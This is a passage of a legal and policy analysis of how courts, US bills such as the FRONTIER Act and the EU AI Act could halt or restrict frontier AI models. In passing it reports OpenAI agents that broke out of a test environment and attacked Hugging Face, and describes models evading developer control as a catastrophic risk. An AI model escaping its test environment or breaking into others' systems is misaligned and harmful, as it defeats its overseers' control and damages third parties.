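Uthmeier has better evidence in recent statements about OpenAI itself. In September, Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, said he saw "a meaningful risk" that people would very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results, and that OpenAI was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Altman told the UN Security Council that month that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans can keep control of them. A court could hold him to that standard, at least rhetorically. But a "meaningful risk" may be well short of a likely harm, and an executive who calls for industry-wide regulation has not agreed to an order against his company alone.

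Former employees use some of the strongest language. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* mentions David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who described the risks as worse than a nuclear power station melting down. OpenAI can object that former employees do not speak for it.

The incidents are probably the best evidence of imminence, because injunctions are meant to prevent repetition and the agents had already misbehaved several times. They also explain why the plaintiffs want to restrict development and not just release. The Hugging Face attack started in a test environment inside OpenAI, so a stay on release would not have prevented it. But hacking by existing models does not by itself show that new models would cause the kind of catastrophe that would justify freezing all of them.

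OpenAI's pause makes the danger look less immediate, but it does not resolve the motion. OpenAI can end the pause at any time, and courts are wary of defendants who stop the disputed conduct only after someone challenges it.

### How far a state court's order reaches

Florida's trade practices act provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware concludes that an order against OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would probably have no force outside Florida. The phrase could instead mean only that a judge in Highlands County can bind a company in every other Florida county. On either reading, the phrase would be a strange basis for controlling research in California.

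Courts can order a company under their jurisdiction to act outside the state, but the Constitution limits how far one state may regulate business in another. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Farmers could avoid that law by not selling in California, whereas Uthmeier's order, if it covered OpenAI's development everywhere, would still apply after the company left Florida.

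A ban on offering a new model to people in Florida would be easier to defend in court. It would also be practical, because a company can estimate users' locations more easily than it can check their nationalities. Difficulty checking nationality led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone. A developer might still change the model for the whole country to avoid losing customers in Florida.

The nonprofits avoid most of this difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and a California court can restrain what they do there. SpaceX is headquartered in Texas, so its AI unit can more easily argue that the law does not apply to its work. If the eight states all won, OpenAI might face eight orders with different definitions of "aligned".

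### How specific an order must be

A company that disobeys an injunction can be fined for contempt, so it must be able to tell from the order what it may not do. Florida's rules require a judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail in the order itself.

Florida's request covers "any" AI models, which on its face includes a small program that filters spam. It also leaves open who the independent third party would be, who would choose it and what standard it would apply. A judge could fill these gaps by naming an evaluator and a set of tests, but would then be writing AI regulation with little technical help. The eight states' condition is even vaguer, because researchers do not agree on whose values a model should be aligned with or how to prove that it is.

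The nonprofits' wording seems more precise, but it may be hard to apply when a new model writes better code than the old one and worse essays. A cheaper model that matches the current one on every test may be more dangerous, because more people can afford to run it. A cap at each company's current best would also keep the five companies in their present order, with the lowest limits on those already behind.

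A court order could be clearer if it held a company to its own published promises, though developers could then avoid it by promising less. The plaintiff in an earlier suit against OpenAI, centred on Hawaii, described his demands as holding the company to such promises in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

### The free-speech objection

A developer would probably argue that blocking a model violates the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance, even when those orders rest on nuisance law. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a scandal-mongering newspaper under a state public nuisance law.

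Whether a model is speech is less clear, and older software cases offer support for both sides. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post an encryption program's source code online, which required an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on how programmers exchange ideas. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but left room for the government to regulate what the code does.

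That distinction decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an injunction against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. The California Supreme Court took a similar view of DeCSS in a trade secrets case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, in 2003. When that case returned to a lower appeals court, the court overturned the injunction anyway, partly because the program had already spread across the internet, as published model weights could do just as fast.

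Weights seem closer to a working program than to Bernstein's source code, because they consist of billions of numbers that people run but do not read. The argument for protection is stronger for a model's answers, which are in ordinary language and which users want to receive.

A federal judge in Florida considered that argument in May 2025, in a suit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. The company said that an order to change the service would infringe its users' right to receive information. The judge rejected this defence at that stage and let most of the case proceed. Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, writes that the judge thought the chatbot's output lacked a speaker who intended to express something. Dinçer works for one of the groups that brought the suit, and the judge's own wording was more tentative.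 She was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026), so an appeal ruling in that case is unlikely.

The private suits over the Florida State University shooting may produce more rulings, which could guide the judge in Florida's own case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a plaintiff's reply to OpenAI's First Amendment defence. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, it again asked the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

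The best reply to the objection is that a court can restrain dangerous conduct even when the defendant also deals in speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop because prostitution was taking place there. An order stopping a model because its agents break into computers would be similar. It is harder to defend an order stopping a model because it explains how to make a pathogen, since that order would target what the model tells people.

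In March 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek such an order. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. The free-speech objection is weakest against the orders on development that these plaintiffs want, because training a model communicates nothing to the public. It would be stronger against a stay on release, especially one on the publication of weights.

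### Engineered bacteria and modified alfalfa

Courts have delayed a new technology at the request of outsiders before. In 1983, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, approved an experiment by scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had removed a gene that helps ice form. The scientists hoped this would protect crops from frost. The experiment would have been the first authorised outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria.

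The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. In May 1984, Judge John Sirica blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any others like it. In February 1985, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, an appeals court lifted the wider ban but upheld the order against the experiment, finding that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field.

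Rifkin only had to show that NIH had skipped a step, which is much easier than proving that a technology nobody has tried outdoors is dangerous. The ruling did not settle how long the delay would last. The Environmental Protection Agency took over the review, and in August 1986 a California state court halted the test again after local opponents sued. The Berkeley scientists sprayed their potatoes in April 1987, a few days after a private company had tested similar bacteria on strawberries. Neither test is known to have caused any harm.

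The Supreme Court made such injunctions harder to get in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to plant Monsanto's alfalfa, engineered to survive a common weedkiller, without preparing a full environmental impact statement. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that bees would carry pollen from the engineered crop into their fields. A trial judge agreed that the department had broken the law. He set aside its decision and also banned almost all new planting of the engineered alfalfa nationwide until the department finished the statement.

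The Supreme Court threw out the ban on planting by seven votes to one. It held that a breach of environmental procedure does not automatically lead to an injunction, and that the challengers must pass the four-part test as in any other case. But it accepted that the growers could sue, because the risk of contamination had already forced them to pay for testing and other precautions. An AI challenger could similarly argue that it can sue because it spent money protecting its computers from agents.

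But both cases began with a federal approval, and an AI release does not need one. The environmental law binds federal agencies. Rifkin could use it against the university because NIH had to approve the test, and he would have had no such claim against a company that needed no approval. One of the bills now before Congress would let AI challengers petition a court instead, if it passed.

Even after the alfalfa growers lost the argument over the injunction, the crop remained illegal to plant until the department acted again, because Monsanto had not contested the part of the trial judge's ruling that set aside the department's approval. The department gave full approval in January 2011, almost four years after the judge had first stopped new planting. An AI model has no such approval to set aside, so if a challenger lost the argument over the injunction, nothing else in the lawsuit would block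 the model's release.

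## American bills and state laws on halting a frontier model

As of early December 2026, American law leaves the timing of a frontier model's release almost entirely to its developer. The federal scheme for early government access is voluntary, and the states that regulate frontier AI mostly require disclosure. The most detailed proposal for changing this is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, possibly after a warning from a private verifier. Congress has not passed it or any competing proposal.

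### Early access under the June executive order

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It calls on developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Developers take part voluntarily, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

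The 30 days end when other partners get access, which may be well before the public does. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that disagrees with the government's testers can release its model anyway. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with Trump refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order also rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But ten days after he signed it, Commerce Department officials used powers they believed they already had under export law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

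### What the state laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company released a model that its framework ruled out as too risky, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, far less than a leading model can earn. Members of the public can report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, but a report does not delay a model's release.

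An outsider might instead sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as the four nonprofits did. That law treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so a plaintiff who had lost money could argue that launching a model without the required report was unlawful. But the company could end the dispute by publishing the report, so any delay would probably be short.

New York's legislature came closer to barring release. In June 2025 it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves enforcement to state officials. In 2024,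 California's legislature passed a comparable ban in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws on frontier safety. None of the three appears to give a rival, an evaluator or a campaign group a right to delay a release. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given outsiders a larger role. Developers certified by state-approved private bodies would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. But certification was optional, so a certifier could not have kept a model off the market by refusing to certify it.

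### How a warning would reach the Secretary of Commerce

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Section 5 would require each of the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

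The IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from one of three sources:

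1. help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available,
2. a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or
3. a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

If the IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The referral does not stop the developer from releasing the model, and the Secretary has no deadline for acting on it and may decide to do nothing. If the developer publishes the model's weights the day after a referral, a later order will achieve very little.

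The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now, but the harm can be uncertain or some way off. A 3% chance of a very grave outcome would probably fail the likelihood test in *Winter*, but it might well count as foreseeable and material under the bill. A judge could still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require something closer to an emergency.

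Another part of the definition would have affected the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic defended its model by showing that other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Rival chatbots would therefore not count. The part of the definition that covers help with weapons has no such restriction, so the developer could still argue that any help its model gave was "publicly available".

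An outside laboratory that finds a flaw has weaker options than the IVO. The bill creates a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or a loss of control. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model might not count as an incident. The laboratory would probably do better to send its evidence to the developer's IVO. If the evidence convinces the IVO that its earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, the IVO must report this to the developer and the Commerce Department within seven days, and must make a referral if the risk is imminent.

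The laboratory could also approach the Secretary, who may act without a referral, so Amazon's approach to senior officials in June would still work under the bill. But if the Secretary ignored the warning, a lawsuit would probably fail. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, and the bill leaves emergency orders to the Secretary's discretion.

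### From a provisional order to a final one

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act creates two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the risk is too imminent to allow it. If the Secretary skips this step, he or she must give the developer written reasons with the order and, promptly afterwards, a chance to fix the problem.

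A final order requires a full written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can issue the order only while a provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing or after the deadline to request one has passed.

Either kind of order can cover release as well as development and internal use, which a stay on release would leave unrestricted. The Secretary can also restrict a model more narrowly, for example by barring certain users or requiring particular safeguards. An order extends to fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model and, unless the order says otherwise, to later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

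Suppose an IVO reaches its conclusion on day 0 and takes the full 72 hours to refer it, and the Secretary serves a provisional order the same day without prior notice. If everyone then uses all the time the bill allows, the timeline would be as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The IVO refers the matter, and the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
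| 13 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| 43 | The Secretary decides the hearing against the developer and issues a final order |
| 48 | The provisional order would have lapsed if there had been no final order |
| 133 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The halt would last 130 days from the day the Secretary served the order. The Secretary could then renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding on the current facts. Repeated provisional orders are more tightly restricted, because the Secretary could not issue another for substantially the same conduct unless the facts were materially different.

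A developer could speed this up by requesting a hearing on the day it received the order, which would bring the deadline for a decision forward to day 33. If it never requested a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order from day 14. That might suit a developer that expects to lose before the Secretary and wants to get to court, because courts cannot review the evidence for a provisional order on its own. But the developer would give up its chance to see everything the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would not have to issue the final order quickly.

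This creates a loophole that would allow the Secretary to keep a provisional order in force for 45 days and then let it lapse without issuing a final order. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would decide it, and no court would review the evidence. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have fitted within this period.

### Getting an order lifted

Unlike Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, every emergency order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any sufficient fix. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the imminent risk had passed. A developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Anthropic trained its new classifier in roughly two weeks. If a developer served on day 3 did the same and applied on day 17, it would have an answer by day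 31, well before the last date for a decision on a hearing. As with Fable 5, making the change officials want may be much quicker than contesting whether it is necessary.

After the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. Suing does not stay the order. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgement.

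The bill applies that same standard to a stay, so the court may stay a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, the bill would require the developer to win its case before it could get temporary relief. This would put the developer in a worse position than under *Nken*, where a party can get a stay by showing that it is likely to win and that the other factors favour it.

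Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million for each day of violation. The largest developers may earn more than that from a model, so the prison terms of up to 10 years for wilful violations are probably the stronger deterrent.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised halts, but officials could avoid section 8 by giving a different reason. Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence services using Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could do the same. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

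### Acting before a hearing

Constitutional due process usually requires the government to hear a company before taking something valuable from it, but courts make exceptions for emergencies if a hearing follows soon enough. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring federal inspectors to stop work at a mine at once if they found an immediate danger to the public. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Secretary had to respond within five days.

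An AI developer could wait 30 days for a decision after asking for a hearing, and the model might lose much of its commercial lead in that time. But the Supreme Court accepted a longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), when it upheld a law that allowed an indicted bank officer to be suspended for up to 90 days before getting a decision. A grand jury had already found probable cause against the officer, which gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's referral, where there is one, could give similar assurance.

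The hearing favours the government. The Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. Courts generally permit this, but it makes a reversal less likely. The Secretary bears the burden of proof but needs only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a company suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information for a reasonable belief. If the bill's phrase means the same, the standard would be much easier to meet than in an ordinary civil case, where the claim must be more likely true than not.

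The basic design would probably survive a due process challenge, because the harms are extreme and the bill provides a hearing with a deadline. A developer would have a better argument if the Secretary skipped advance notice without a good reason, such as when the model's launch was still a month away, but might not be able to make that argument in time. During a provisional order, courts can hear claims that section 8 itself is unconstitutional, including on free-speech grounds, but the bill does not clearly let them hear a claim that the Secretary applied a valid law unfairly. The simplest fix would be to let a judge review provisional orders within a few days.

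### Verifiers paid by the companies they assess

The Supreme Court has been hostile to laws that let private businesses regulate others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding hours and wages for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a similar challenge to a private company that helps run a telecoms subsidy fund, because the FCC kept the final say.

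The FRONTIER Act is consistent with the cases that the government won, because an IVO can only report and refer, while the Secretary makes the finding and issues the order. A law under which an IVO's referral automatically stayed a release would be much easier to challenge, because a private company could then stop another company's product without any official agreeing. Defenders of such a law could reply that Congress had set the consequence and the IVO only determined a fact. That reply would be weaker if the test were vague, and whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is a very vague test.

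The IVO's incentives look like a bigger problem than its constitutional position. The developer picks its own IVO and presumably pays it, so an IVO known to be strict may lose business. The bill bans any payment that depends on the result of the separate annual audit it requires of large developers, but it has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations.

The bill's immunity clause could make the problem worse. An IVO is immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk materialising, unless wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. This protects an IVO that wrongly passed a dangerous model, but it does not clearly protect one whose mistaken referral cost its client a month of sales, because no catastrophe occurred. The IVO could argue that the law required the referral, but it would still face a dispute with its main source of income.

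The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A cautious IVO might therefore list every conceivable weakness to protect itself. The duty to refer has one clear advantage over a right to object. A rival could demand money to withdraw its petition, but an IVO that has found an imminent catastrophic risk cannot lawfully drop the matter in exchange for payment.

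Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, argues that competing IVOs can keep improving their methods, while a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. It also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is fair because an IVO could find serious weaknesses for years without finding one that allowed the Secretary to act. Until the Secretary can act, the developer must respond in writing to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out.

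Competition between IVOs will help only if they have good methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a policy blueprint from OpenAI, points out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methodologies that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, although the bill partly allows for it, because developers would not have to retain an IVO until up to a year after the first suitable one was licensed. The Secretary's emergency power has no such delay and could be used long before any IVOs existed to send referrals.

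### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

In October, four months after the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models, the company was privately circulating a bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the draft. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each lab and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To halt a model, the department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington. The bill would bar all other agencies from suspending models.

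The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the reported list of causes leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

Going to a judge first largely answers the due process objection, because someone independent of both sides would review the evidence before the developer lost anything. It would also be harder for a secretary with a grudge against a company to act on it. Court review takes time, although federal judges can issue restraining orders within hours when the facts are clear. A judge with no technical staff might also struggle to assess a disputed jailbreak and could rely heavily on the evaluator's report, which would give the evaluator more influence than an IVO has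 under the FRONTIER Act.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is more favourable to developers, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in taking this power away from the department that had just used it against the company, but that does not make the argument for a judge wrong. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the proposal as an early, private draft.

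Senators were also working on a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. In September, the negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

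| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, with details unsettled |
| When a judge sees the evidence | After a final order, if the developer sues | Before any halt | After the decision, if the developer sues |
| Who must warn the government | A licensed IVO, within 72 hours | A registered evaluator, within 72 hours | Unsettled |
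| Status at the end of November 2026 | In committee, with a rewrite under way | Private draft | No bill text as of mid-September |

Other proposals in Congress do not depend on an outside warning. One would require developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Unless the law allowed someone to extend this fixed waiting period, the developer could release the model when it ended, regardless of what the testers had found.

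The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that companies already offer to others, so it could not hold back a first release. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

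A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. As The Standard describes it, the bill would pause the development of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and keep unreleased ones off the market until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. No one would have to show that a particular model was dangerous. Both this bill and the kill switch bill are in committee.

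### The FRONTIER Act after the midterm elections

Rep. Jay Obernolte has presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep regulation current without undermining American innovation (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). In September, he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, as part of a larger package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

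Democrats won both chambers in the midterms on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her fellow sponsor, Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to start again. The Senate talks face a similar reset, because Thune will lose control of the floor and Cruz will lose control of the committee.

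The sponsors disagree mainly about the role of the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit category includes any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, so a state could not require a private certifier's consent before a launch.

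The ban would not affect general laws that do not target AI developers, so Florida could still rely on its trade practices act. But the ban would let OpenAI argue that the order Florida wants is in effect a state approval requirement, because it would make the development of new models depend on independent approval.

Industry groups want a single national standard, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. If that version passed, a state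 could still try to write a stay on release into its own law, though it would have to overcome the same free speech and interstate commerce objections as the lawsuits now in state courts.

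## European powers to restrict a model and complaints that trigger them

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Congress is still debating a similar power. Outsiders can send the Commission warnings, but it does not have to act on them, and it does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026. Outsiders in Europe have had more success delaying AI products through data protection law, which lets regulators restrict how developers use personal data.

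### From a warning to a withdrawal

Articles 89 to 93 of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers to restrict a model and the complaints that can trigger them. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles since 2 August 2026, and its website has the current wording of *Article 90*, *Article 91* and *Article 93*. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

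| Step | Who can start it | What the Commission must do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 89) | A company that has built an AI system on the model | Examine the complaint, with no duty to act on it | Nothing yet |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Nothing, though it may use its powers | Nothing yet |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission, on its own initiative or at the panel's request | Nothing, even if the panel asks | Supply the information |
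| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission | Consult the member states' AI Board first | Give access to the model |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | Judge whether the measure is necessary and appropriate | Comply or risk a fine |

Only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain about a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints only about models already on the EU market. The Commission promises to examine complaints but sets no deadline for a decision, and filing one does not suspend anything. Its general *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. A campaign group or testing laboratory therefore has no formal right to complain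 about a frontier model unless it builds a product on it. A rival developer has that right if it uses the model in one of its own products, so Amazon, which has used Anthropic's models in its Alexa+ assistant, would probably qualify.

The EU has given outsiders more power over some other AI products. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

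For someone worried about a catastrophe, the scientific panel is a better route than a complaint. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They include Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who have both led organisations that test frontier models, so an outside laboratory should not find it hard to reach a member. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Meeting that standard is much easier than showing likely harm under the *Winter* test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, while a third of the members can authorise asking the Commission to seek information from a developer.

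An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only help to interpret EU law. If the Commission ignored a well-reasoned alert, it would face awkward questions from the panel it appointed, but the developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

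Once the Commission asks for information, the developer must supply it, and the Commission can fine the developer for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code.

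Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting steps to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, though withdrawal is harsher. A developer would surely argue that the general EU principle of proportionality requires similar evidence.

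The developer normally has a right to be heard first. A recital in the Act, as reproduced in Springlex's unofficial online copy, gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, including at least 10 working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises during the suspension of Fable 5 could have taken this form, which would have made them enforceable.

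These steps would do little to help a laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw a week before a launch. It has no right to complain, so it would have to persuade a majority of the panel, and the Commission would then have to decide to act. Even if both happened within a day, the developer's 10 working days would end after the launch unless the Commission treated the case as urgent. Articles 89 to 93 contain no power to pause a release while the Commission investigates, and they set no deadline for acting on a warning.

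### Models that are not yet on the market

The Commission may have no power over an unreleased model, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. This exclusion seems to conflict with the claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The notice gives the Commission time to prepare but does not delay the launch.

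The July attack on Hugging Face has brought this gap into dispute, because OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they broke out. Several lawyers think the testing exclusion covers the attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* supports the official's view by noting that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test its agents on a real company. Even if the Commission is right, its argument applies only after a model has escaped, so it would not help anyone trying to stop a well-contained model from going on sale.

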